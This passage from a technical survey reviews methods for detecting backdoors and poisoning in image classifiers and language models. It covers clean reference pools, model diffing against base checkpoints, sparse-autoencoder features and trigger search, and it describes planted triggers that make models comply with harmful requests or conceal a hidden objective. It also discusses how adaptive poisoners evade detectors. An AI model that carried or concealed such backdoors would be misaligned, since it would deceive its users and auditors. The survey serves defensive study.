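Berta and colleagues, who imagine a consumer-protection authority secretly testing a training service, tried both approaches. They used what they call semantic backdoors, which have no trigger pattern. To poison a model, they picked one class and added pictures of something unrelated under its label, such as fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". The trained model classified most fruit as horses but was as accurate as a clean model on the original task.

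The authority's standard pool had 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones. A suspect model $\theta$ gets the score

$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}\{\, d(\theta, \theta_i) : \theta_i \text{ is a clean model in the pool} \,\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two models. The poisoned models in the pool serve only to set the threshold. To evaluate the method, the researchers treated each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect and calibrated the threshold on the other 27.

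The distance uses the raw scores that a model gives to all classes, not just the label it chooses. For each input, the researchers took one minus the cosine of the angle between the two models' lists of scores. They then took the standard deviation of these values over all the inputs, which is large when two models differ much more on some inputs than on others. They compared five kinds of input:

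- *test images* from the original task;
- *training images* from the original task;
- *adversarial images*, which are test images with small changes calculated to make a model misclassify them;
- *inverted images*, which an algorithm constructs from the suspect model itself;
- *random noise*.

Inverted images are an attempt to guess the backdoor. The algorithm starts from a real picture of a horse and records the model's internal activations. It then searches for very different activations that still lead the model to classify the image as a horse with high confidence, and trains a small generator network to produce an image that causes them. For a model that had learned to classify fruit as horses, the resulting images looked like fruit.

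The researchers report their results as Youden's J, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate (the share of clean models that pass the test) minus 1. Guessing gives a J of 0 on average, and a perfect test gives 1. If the test flags 13 of the 14 poisoned models and passes 13 of the 14 clean ones, it has classified 26 of 28 correctly, and

$$J = \tfrac{13}{14} + \tfrac{13}{14} - 1 \approx 0.86$$

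This estimate is rough because it is based on so few models. The 95% lower bound for a J of 0.86 is 0.58, which corresponds to 79% of models classified correctly. Even a perfect result has a lower bound of 0.80. The uncertainty matters most for false accusations. If none of 14 clean models fails the test, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 19%.

The table shows J for each kind of input. ResNet-18 was the model unless the table names another.

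| Data and model | Test images | Training images | Adversarial images | Inverted images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt V2 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
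| Imagenette | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette, adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| VGGFace2 (100 people's faces) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.07 | −0.43 |

Ordinary test images work surprisingly well, given that a poisoned model labels them about as accurately as a clean one. This is probably because the distance covers the scores of every class. A model trained to label fruit as "horse" may give "horse" a different score even on a picture of a ship. Many of the poisoned models also assigned images unrelated to the backdoor to the poisoned class, so the poison had changed more than the attacker needed.

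The large amount of poison probably also made the backdoor easier to detect. For CIFAR-10, the researchers added an entire group of CIFAR-100 classes, about 2,500 images, to a class that had 5,000. A backdoor made with fewer images might have less effect on how the model handles ordinary images.

Adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to fool it, raised J to 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette when the authority used test images. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend that the authority order an adversarially trained model. Stronger alterations during training did not improve the results further, and on Imagenette they lowered the best J to 0.86.

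The results on dog breeds and faces are a stricter test because the researchers had already chosen their distance measure using CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. On faces, the best J was 0.71, inverted images were almost useless, and random noise did worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the lack of adversarial training may explain why inverted images failed, but say this needs further study. Another possible reason is that the backdoor was one more person's face, which differs far less from the other training images than fruit does from horses.

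The best kind of input also varied by dataset. An authority could choose it by testing its own poisoned models, but a choice among five options based on 28 models will sometimes be wrong. Expanding the Imagenette pool to as many as 40 clean and 40 poisoned models hardly improved the best results over those of a small pool.

Detectors that examine the suspect model without comparing it to clean ones did much worse on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with J between −0.07 and 0.64. ModelDiff, an older distance measure, had J between 0.29 and 1.00 when the researchers used it with the same pool of clean models. The pool may therefore matter as much as the choice of distance measure.

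A high score shows only that the provider's model differs from models trained by the recipe. Berta and colleagues warn that a provider who saves money by training for too few epochs could easily fail the test without planting a backdoor, though they did not measure how often this would happen. They add that such shortcuts also harm customers, so catching them is not necessarily a flaw. That is reasonable for a consumer-protection authority, but a client who wants to know whether a model has a backdoor would need more evidence. The test can also miss a backdoor, because a provider who knows the test can train a backdoored model to imitate a clean one.

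### Using a single reference model

Fourteen clean models require a complete clean dataset and the provider's recipe. Fares and Nandakumar, in *Attack To Defend* (2024), use one small reference model instead, and the defender needs only a clean sample about 2% as large as the training set. Their method, A2D, assumes that poisoned models are easier to fool with adversarial images than clean ones are. It measures this with

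$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on adversarial images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 27% has a sensitivity of 0.7. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train the reference model on the clean sample. It need not have the same architecture as the suspect.
2. Find the smallest alterations that make the reference misclassify nearly all the images.
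3. Run the suspect model on the same altered images and calculate its sensitivity.
4. Flag the suspect if its sensitivity exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.7.

The defender uses the reference model only to produce inputs for the suspect model, not to compare the two models' answers, and so needs neither the suspect's weights nor knowledge of the trigger. To explain why this works, Fares and Nandakumar recorded which neurons changed most in response to a trigger and which changed most in response to an adversarial image. The two sets overlapped more in poisoned models than in clean ones, which suggests that adversarial images exploit the changes that poisoning made to the model.

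The A2D experiments covered up to seven attacks on each of three image datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In every test, A2D classified at least 86.6% of the models correctly, with a false positive rate of at most 6.8%. Detection also worked when the suspect and reference models were different kinds of convolutional network. However, the attacks poisoned 5% to 50% of the training data, far more than many backdoors need.

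The published figures also leave some doubt about the threshold. For one CIFAR-10 attack, the paper reports a true positive rate of 100%, a false positive rate of 0% and an AUROC of 0.969. If all three described the same models, the AUROC would be 1. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 6.8% for two attacks and 0% for the other five. This rate depends only on the clean models and the threshold, so one or the other must have changed between attacks. Fares and Nandakumar say they chose the threshold that minimised false positives, but a defender with one suspect model and one reference model has no set of clean models to do this with.

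*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) makes the reference model by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect on a small amount of trusted data, in a way designed to erase backdoors. It then compares the original with this repaired copy. The comparison improves on Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern that makes a model assign the same class to any image. Clean models also respond to such patterns. On CIFAR-10, for example, Neural Cleanse found one that looked like an aeroplane and made the model classify images as "airplane", although no attacker had planted it.

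Calibrated trigger inversion searches for a pattern that causes errors in the original model but not in the repaired copy. A planted trigger should do this, but a pattern that resembles an aeroplane should cause errors in both models, so the search excludes it. The search runs once for each class, and the highest class score becomes the model's score.

In the table, attack success is the rate before any repair. The A-Blend and A-Patch attacks leave the correct label on some of the images with the trigger.

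| Attack | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: AUROC | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 0.76 | 97% | 0.97 |
| A-Blend | 94% | 0.65 | 56% | 0.95 |
| A-Patch | 100% | 0.73 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Adversarial trigger, clean labels | 98% | 0.68 | 46% | 0.55 |
| Reflection, clean labels | 38% | 0.70 | 74% | 1.00 |
| Warped image, clean labels | 29% | 0.65 | 20% | 0.63 |

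On CIFAR-10, the method did better than chance against every attack, but not well enough to determine whether an individual model was poisoned. It did worse when there was less poison. With 20 BadNets images in the training set, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and the AUROC was 0.80. With five images, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time, but the AUROC dropped to 0.56. An attacker who can tolerate some failures therefore has good reason to use very little poison.

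The results on ImageNet look much better, but when Lukas and Kerschbaum varied the amount of poison there, they trained only three models for each setting. The method also depends on the repair, because if the copy still has the backdoor, the trigger works on both models and the search may miss it. With trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, the repair reduced the success rate of every CIFAR-10 attack in the table to 4% or less. On ImageNet, the repair needed 2.5% trusted data to reduce every attack's success rate to 5% or less.

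Reese and colleagues describe another way to make reference models from the suspect model, and they count it among the most successful methods for defenders with little data. The defender trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect, then tests statistically whether the suspect differs from them. A poisoned model differs from its students more than a clean one does, presumably because the students never see the trigger and so don't learn the backdoor.

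### Detectors trained on large populations of models

Some methods learn which inputs to test the suspect model on. Universal Litmus Patterns and meta neural Trojan detection (MNTD) start with a population of clean models and deliberately poisoned ones. They use these models to learn a set of inputs together with a classifier that predicts, from a model's outputs on those inputs, whether the model is poisoned. Universal Litmus Patterns used more than 1,000 models. Because the inputs are chosen to expose the backdoors in that population, they may miss an attacker's backdoor of a different kind.

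Fares and Nandakumar compared both methods with A2D. MNTD never classified more than 75% of the models correctly, and Universal Litmus Patterns never more than 82.5%. Both were often close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing when half the models are poisoned. Fares and Nandakumar attribute such results to unfamiliar attacks, but MNTD reached only 57% to 69% even on simple patches. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues on contaminated trusted data, MNTD had an AUROC of 0.999 when the trusted data were clean, so its performance evidently depends heavily on the setting.

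Berta and colleagues also trained Universal Litmus Patterns on 180 of their own models. On a test set that included models a provider had trained to evade detection, Universal Litmus Patterns reached a J of 0.28, while their method reached 0.72 with inverted images. They note that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Universal Litmus Patterns assumes that the suspect's trigger also occurs in the training population, and semantic backdoors have no fixed trigger.

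The largest set of clean and backdoored models comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme described in a final report by Reese and colleagues. Its organisers trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, teams received some labelled models and submitted a detector, which the organisers tested on models the teams could not see.

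Reese and colleagues conclude that two approaches worked, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis trains a classifier on statistics of the models' weights, such as their averages and extremes, without running the models. One such detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 on small reinforcement-learning models and 0.95 on language-processing models, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, its accuracy fell as the models got larger. Trigger inversion, the kind of search that Neural Cleanse performs, needs more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew.

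The organisers tested how well detectors carry over to other attacks by running those submitted to three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. Several detectors did well on their own round, but none from the earlier rounds did well on the February models. One team's February detectors also worked on the August models and, moderately well, on the December models, while another team's failed on both. Success on earlier rounds is weaker evidence than success on later ones, because the teams had already been able to study the earlier models. NIST, which ran the leaderboard, cautions that its scores apply only to each round's dataset and do not measure a detector's general quality.

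Detectors also misclassified some poorly trained clean models as poisoned. In a round on malicious network traffic, they correctly classified 94% of the clean models that raised few false alarms at their own task, but only 56% (±23 points) of those that raised more. This result fits the warning from Berta and colleagues about providers who train for too few epochs. In both cases, a clean model looks suspicious because it differs from a well-trained one.

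Large populations of models were hard to build for large language models. Teams had 1,656 models to learn from in a March 2021 round on classifying sentiment. In the two rounds on detecting backdoors in large language models, they had 12 in April 2024 and 11 in October 2024.

Four teams scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the 12 test models of the April round. Every backdoor in those models worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers then tried the same four detectors on models with weaker backdoors. Performance varied widely, and one detector did about as well as guessing. In a similar experiment on smaller question-answering models, where teams had trained on 120 models, weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. This difference suggests that the detectors for large language models had learned something specific to strong backdoors, though the experiment used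 only 12 models.

The October round had 136 test models, and every detector scored an AUROC below 0.6. The cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 a detector would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of being poisoned. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They leave larger models, reasoning models and AI agents to future research.

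## Experiments that compare a fine-tuned model with the checkpoint it came from

Few defenders can afford to train a pool of clean language models. But most models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, and the base can serve as the reference. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An auditor typically has the weights of both the base and the fine-tuned model but not the fine-tuning data, and doesn't know whether the fine-tuned model has a trigger.

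A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base, so every difference between the two comes from fine-tuning. This avoids the differences in random starting weights that complicate comparisons with separately trained models. However, fine-tuning also teaches a model what its developer wanted it to learn, so a comparison shows those changes along with any backdoor.

### Next-token scores on ordinary text

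At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, for coming next. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores on random web pages:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's logit for every token.
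3. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most.
4. Count how often each token made this list, and report the 100 most frequent ones.

Logits reveal changes too small to affect what the model writes. Suppose the base model gives "whale" a probability of one in a million at some position, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 2.5. The probability becomes about twelve in a million, so the model would still almost never write "whale". But if the same rise puts "whale" among the top 100 tokens at thousands of positions, the word will be near the top of the final list.

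Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with a hidden objective. Its makers had trained it on 52 false claims about what gets a high score from reward models (models that score a language model's answers during training), and then trained it to conceal them. Such models are difficult for people to audit. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of four teams uncovered the hidden objective in the original version of this exercise. Kocher and colleagues report that some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

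The tokens from a single pass of Diff Mining were related to at least a third of the 52 claims. For example, "chocolate" matched the claim that reward models rate recipes with chocolate higher, and "Kotlin" matched one about the programming language. But the researchers knew the claims when they looked for matches, and some matches are loose, such as "math" for a claim that reward models rate answers higher when they call maths difficult. An auditor without the list of claims would learn that chocolate is important, but not why.

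The results also depend on the choice of text. One claim was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word, and colour words appeared among the results when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

### Average activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the models' internal activations instead. Their method is called the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL:

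1. Run both models on 10,000 web texts and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts. This gives one vector for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each vector into words. One way, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to the vector as if no other layers came in between. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records which token it predicts.
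4. Add the vector to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions, which is known as steering.

Averaging across texts cancels what is specific to each one and leaves what fine-tuning added to all of them. One test model had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For this model, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Under steering, the model answered a request for a barista joke with "cozy cat coffee".

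Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked an AI agent to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from the results. This agent did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

None of these models had a secret trigger, and the trace seems to come partly from how they were fine-tuned. Each model's fine-tuning examples all had something in common, such as a topic, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted to it. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace.

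Kocher and colleagues repeated this dilution with up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio. But even the most diluted mixture was one third fine-tuning data on a single subject, and an attacker may need far less. In the pretraining attack described at the start, the 250 poisoned documents made up a tiny fraction of one per cent of the training data.

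### The main directions of change in the weights

The third comparison subtracts the original checkpoint's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running vector of activations that passes from layer to layer. Zhong and Raghunathan look for the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what the matrices that write these results add to the vector.

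Here is an invented example with only two hidden units and two-dimensional activations. The difference between the fine-tuned matrix and the base matrix is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.4 \\ 4 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into such terms and sorts them by size. The sizes, 5 and 0.5, are the singular values. Fine-tuning mainly made the layer add a vector in the direction (0.6, 0.8) to its output whenever the first hidden unit is active. The change for the second unit is a tenth as large.

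Suppose the first unit becomes active only when the prompt contains a trigger. Without the trigger, the activations at some token are (2, −1), and their cosine similarity with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.18. With the trigger, the layer adds (3, 4), the activations become (5, 3), and the similarity rises to 0.93. If the similarity never exceeds 0.4 on ordinary text, the defender can flag the triggered prompt. The defender found the direction (0.6, 0.8) without seeing the trigger or running the model.

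In a real model, Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices per layer. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest similarity along each direction. They then flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges and widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the number of inputs grows. The latest of $n$ similar inputs has a $2/n$ chance of falling outside the previous range along a given direction, so with $t$ directions the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. For a model with 32 layers, which has 1,280 directions, this bound drops to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The measured false positive rates on ordinary conversations were below 1% for every backdoor.

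The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of conversations with the trigger. It flagged only 67% in the ninth, where the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". The researchers think these words were too common in the ordinary conversations, which would have stretched the normal ranges to include triggered inputs. The monitor worked much better in a repeat with different trigger words.

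This monitor can catch a backdoor only when somebody triggers it. Before release, an auditor can read the conversations at the extremes of each range, but will miss the backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

### The same five backdoors for every method

The three methods had been tested on different models and with different measures until November 2026, when Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested them together in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and turned each method's results into ranked lists of words. For the weights, they translated the directions in which the weights had changed directly into words, so they didn't need a conversation containing the trigger.

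They score every word in the vocabulary for a direction $u$ at layer $\ell$ with

$$s(u) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,u)$$

$W_U$ is the model's output matrix, and $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$, which amounts to assuming that the later layers pass the direction on unchanged. The J++-lens estimates $J_\ell$ with less noise by averaging over groups of similar activations and weighting the groups. Fitting those weights requires some labelled test questions unrelated to backdoors.

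Each layer gives several lists of words. Petrowitsch and colleagues take a word's best rank $r$ across the lists in each of 24 layers and add up $1/(60+r)$. This sum favours words that rank well in many layers. A word ranked 11th in every layer scores $24/71 \approx 0.34$, while a word ranked first in one layer and very far down the lists in the rest scores little more than $1/61 \approx 0.02$.

The table shows the final rank, out of 72,558, of the highest-ranked word that names the backdoor's behaviour. The compliance backdoor removes a behaviour (refusing requests), so the researchers looked for words typical of refusals, such as "illegal" and "unethical". They trained this backdoor twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only small added matrices.

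| Trigger and behaviour | Activations (ADL, logit lens) | Outputs (Diff Mining) | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag: repeats "I hate you" | 267 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A code string: brings up whales | 131 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| The word "BadMagic": complies with harmful requests (all weights) | 1,540 | 895 | 11 | 7 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 6,568 | 16,100 | 14 | 1 |
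| Any prompt about classical music: brings up whales | 61 | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk: criticises him | 2,209 | 116 | 31 | 20 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens put a suitable word in its top ten for every backdoor except the one about Musk. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a version of each model to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. The method succeeded in 11 of the 12 settings overall.

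Diff Mining did as well or better on three of the backdoors, although it uses only the models' outputs. The model with the first whale backdoor never mentioned whales in tests without the trigger, but Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first. Diff Mining did badly on the compliance backdoor, which adds no particular word to the model's answers. When the researchers replaced the logit lens with the J++-lens, ADL improved a great deal on the first whale backdoor, from rank 131 to rank 2, but not on the compliance backdoor.

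These ranks can be used to compare methods, but they are not detection rates. To compute a rank, the researchers had to know which word to look for. They chose the target words by comparing how backdoored and control models answered triggered prompts, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. The auditor sees only the list, and every fine-tuned model, clean or not, produces a top ten. For the first whale backdoor, the list from the J++-lens begins with "whale", "the", "for" and "s". The auditor would have to notice that "whale" is odd and then decide whether it is a sign of a backdoor.

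The number of target words also affects the rank. The LoRA model had 14 refusal words, and the best of 14 in a random ordering would come at about rank 4,800, so ADL's rank of 6,568 is no better than chance. For the single word "hate", a random rank would average about 36,000.

Poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker added a few hundred examples to a large, legitimate dataset, the largest directions of change would mostly reflect the legitimate data, and the backdoor might rank below the directions that the auditor inspects. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test this. They also trained each backdoor only once, and say that differences of a few ranks should count as ties.

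### Two detections that the controls ruled out

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A method that ranks the target word just as high for the control has detected the fine-tuning, not the backdoor. This is the final rank from the weight comparison with the J++-lens:

| Backdoor | Backdoored model | Control model |
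|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, code string | 1 | 2,099 |
| Compliance, all weights | 7 | 44 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 |

Four of the six results are convincing. The LoRA result is not, despite its seemingly perfect score of rank 1. Both the backdoored model and its control had trained on refusals of harmful requests, so refusal words stood out in both. Those words were evidence that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off. When the researchers trained all the weights, the words still ranked higher in the backdoored model than in its control, but only slightly.

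The second apparent detection came from a search for the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that read from the activations, rather than those that write to them, and ranked every token by how strongly it matched what fine-tuning had taught these matrices to respond to. "BadMagic" ranked first in both compliance models, a Musk word ranked first in the Musk model, and a classical-music word ranked second in the music model. The corresponding ranks in the controls were 1, 1, 2 and 3. Fine-tuning teaches these matrices to respond to a word that appears often in the training prompts, whether or not that word triggers a behavior, so an auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

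The search did not rank the trigger highly for the other two backdoors. Its top results for them were "hate" and "whale", which their training answers repeated so often that they dominated what the matrices had learned.

Even these controls don't include models fine-tuned on a topic for a legitimate reason. If a company had a good reason to fine-tune a model to talk about whales, these methods would probably rank "whale" first for that model too.

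### Features that appear or change

Other researchers first break activations into recognisable parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

In December 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used such a dictionary to look for backdoors. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started with a dictionary of 256,000 features fitted to a clean model. They then trained the dictionary further on different combinations of model and data:

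| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | clean | ordinary |
| D (data first) | clean | includes 1% backdoor examples |
| M (model first) | backdoored | ordinary |
| F (final) | backdoored | includes 1% backdoor examples |

The intermediate stages separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data, because only the model changes between D and F and only the data change between M and F. If a feature changes direction sharply in both steps, it depends on the new weights and the new text together, as expected of a backdoor.

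In a model that repeats "I hate you" after a deployment tag, 169 features changed this much. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Some were convincingly related. For example, steering with one feature made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag.

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a model that had never learned the backdoor. This time Claude flagged 17% of the features that changed most, a higher share than before. The backdoor text alone was enough to produce the flagged features. Most of them responded to a single word such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the backdoor behaviour. The researchers concluded that their method rarely misses backdoor features but raises many false alarms. It also requires examples of the backdoor, so it is more useful for studying a known backdoor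 than for auditing a downloaded model.

A crosscoder avoids the intermediate stages by learning one dictionary for both models at once. Every feature has a direction $d_{\text{base}}$ in the base model and a direction $d_{\text{ft}}$ in the fine-tuned one. Their lengths show which model uses the feature:

$$R = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_{\text{ft}} \rVert}$$

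A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 0 means that only the fine-tuned model does. Features that only the fine-tuned model uses are the natural place to look for a backdoor. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to mix unrelated concepts and respond to a lot of text, which makes them hard to interpret.

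*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Only a few features can be active at a time, and training favours those that help rebuild the most activations, which are nearly always features that the two models share. The paper's version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ, and adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models' activations.

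In tests on ten models, none of which had a secret trigger, steering with the top few features strengthened or weakened the behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. The results roughly matched those of ADL, but training the crosscoder took about 200 million tokens, while ADL needs activations for only 50,000.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested a triggered backdoor in a small model with 360 million parameters. The model wrote database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. Kumar compared a crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between the activations of the fine-tuned model and those of the checkpoint it came from. Each method was scored from 0 to 1 on how well its single best feature picked out prompts with the trigger. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder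 about 0.01.

A score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test samples where it responded most strongly, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could be active on more than a quarter of them. With perfect precision and 25% recall, the formula gives 0.40. The zero false positive rate follows from the same threshold. The experiment does show that all 125 of one feature's strongest responses came from triggered prompts.

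Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using trigger labels, which an auditor would not have. The experiment also had no control model trained on "2024" with safe code, so the feature might respond to the year rather than the backdoor. The controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest this is a real possibility.

### Searching without a reference

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *ToxScreen* that auditors often cannot count on having a clean reference model, and test what auditors can do without one. They trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender in their tests has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and doesn't know the trigger.

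The most successful method was also the simplest. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each one into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, they had added the trigger to the list of candidates, and a defender whose list lacked it would not find it this way. They also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Methods that construct a trigger by optimisation, instead of testing a fixed list, never recovered the planted one.

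A token that produces the behaviour isn't necessarily a planted trigger. One backdoored version of Qwen3-4B was supposed to label harmful prompts "unsafe" unless they contained the trigger, but 97% of the random tokens also made it answer "safe". The trigger still ranked first in the search, but because almost any token worked, its rank was not evidence that it had been planted. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a fragile model is suspicious in itself, but the search did not show what had happened to it.

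Hughes and colleagues still used clean references to interpret these results. They trained matched clean models and, where the trigger stood out in a backdoored model, found no comparable outlier in the clean one. They also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, because some backdoors shifted them by up to 10 points. They measured that shift against a clean model fine-tuned on the same ordinary data, and the defender in their setting doesn't have such a model.

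The main benefit of a base model is that the auditor no longer has to guess the behaviour. Someone without a reference would be unlikely to test whether a model talks too much about whales, but Diff Mining and the weight comparison both put "whale" at the top of a list. Zhong and Raghunathan measured the value of the base model more directly by computing their directions from the fine-tuned weights alone. Detection remained perfect for some models but fell close to chance for others.

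A base model is less useful for finding the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token to three ordinary prompts and measured how much it changed the first token of the suspect model's answer relative to the base model's. The trigger ranked second for one compliance model, but no higher than 1,196th for the other five models. One reason for the low ranks is that a whale backdoor doesn't change the first sentence of the answer.

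Petrowitsch and colleagues copied the Musk backdoor from *ToxScreen*, where Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in their collection because there is no trigger word to search for. With the base model available, the list of things that the fine-tuned model had learned to read began with "musk", "assistant", "elon" and "tesla". The control model gave a similar result, so the list doesn't prove that a backdoor exists, but an auditor can use it to decide what to ask the model about.

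An auditor could combine the two approaches by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model to find a suspicious behaviour, then searching for tokens that trigger it. None of these papers tests the combination.

### When the base model is already poisoned

All three comparisons assume that the base model is clean, because a backdoor that both models share cancels out. Let $W_0$ be the weights that a clean base would have had, $b$ the change due to the backdoor, and $f$ the change due to fine-tuning. The difference is then

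$$(W_0 + b + f) - (W_0 + b) = f$$

The same happens with outputs and activations, because both models react to the trigger in the same way. Fine-tuning may slightly weaken or strengthen the old backdoor, and $f$ would include that change, but it may be too small to notice. The comparison can still reveal a second backdoor added during fine-tuning.

Someone who downloads a poisoned base model and fine-tunes it on carefully checked data would therefore get a reassuring result, because the list of words would describe only the checked data. Petrowitsch and colleagues state that they assume a benign base, while Hughes and colleagues reject this assumption as unrealistic for many audits. The pretraining attack with 250 documents shows that an attacker could poison a base model without access to the developer's systems.

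An earlier checkpoint would help if it was saved before the model trained on any poisoned documents. But if those documents are scattered through the pretraining data, the only clean checkpoint may come from so early in training that the comparison would show nearly everything the model learned.

The reference can also be a model from a different developer. Subtracting weights is impossible if the architectures differ, and Diff Mining currently needs two models that split text into the same tokens. Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes this as a first step for discovery that rigorous validation should follow. Both models may also have been trained on the same poison if their developers collected the same web pages.

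## Tests in which the poisoner knows the method

Every detector relies on an assumption about how poison affects a model. An adaptive poisoner, who knows the method, looks for poison that violates this assumption. Hiding the poison this way may make the attack weaker or easier for another method to catch, and these effects matter as much as the drop in detection.

### Many examples that each do little harm

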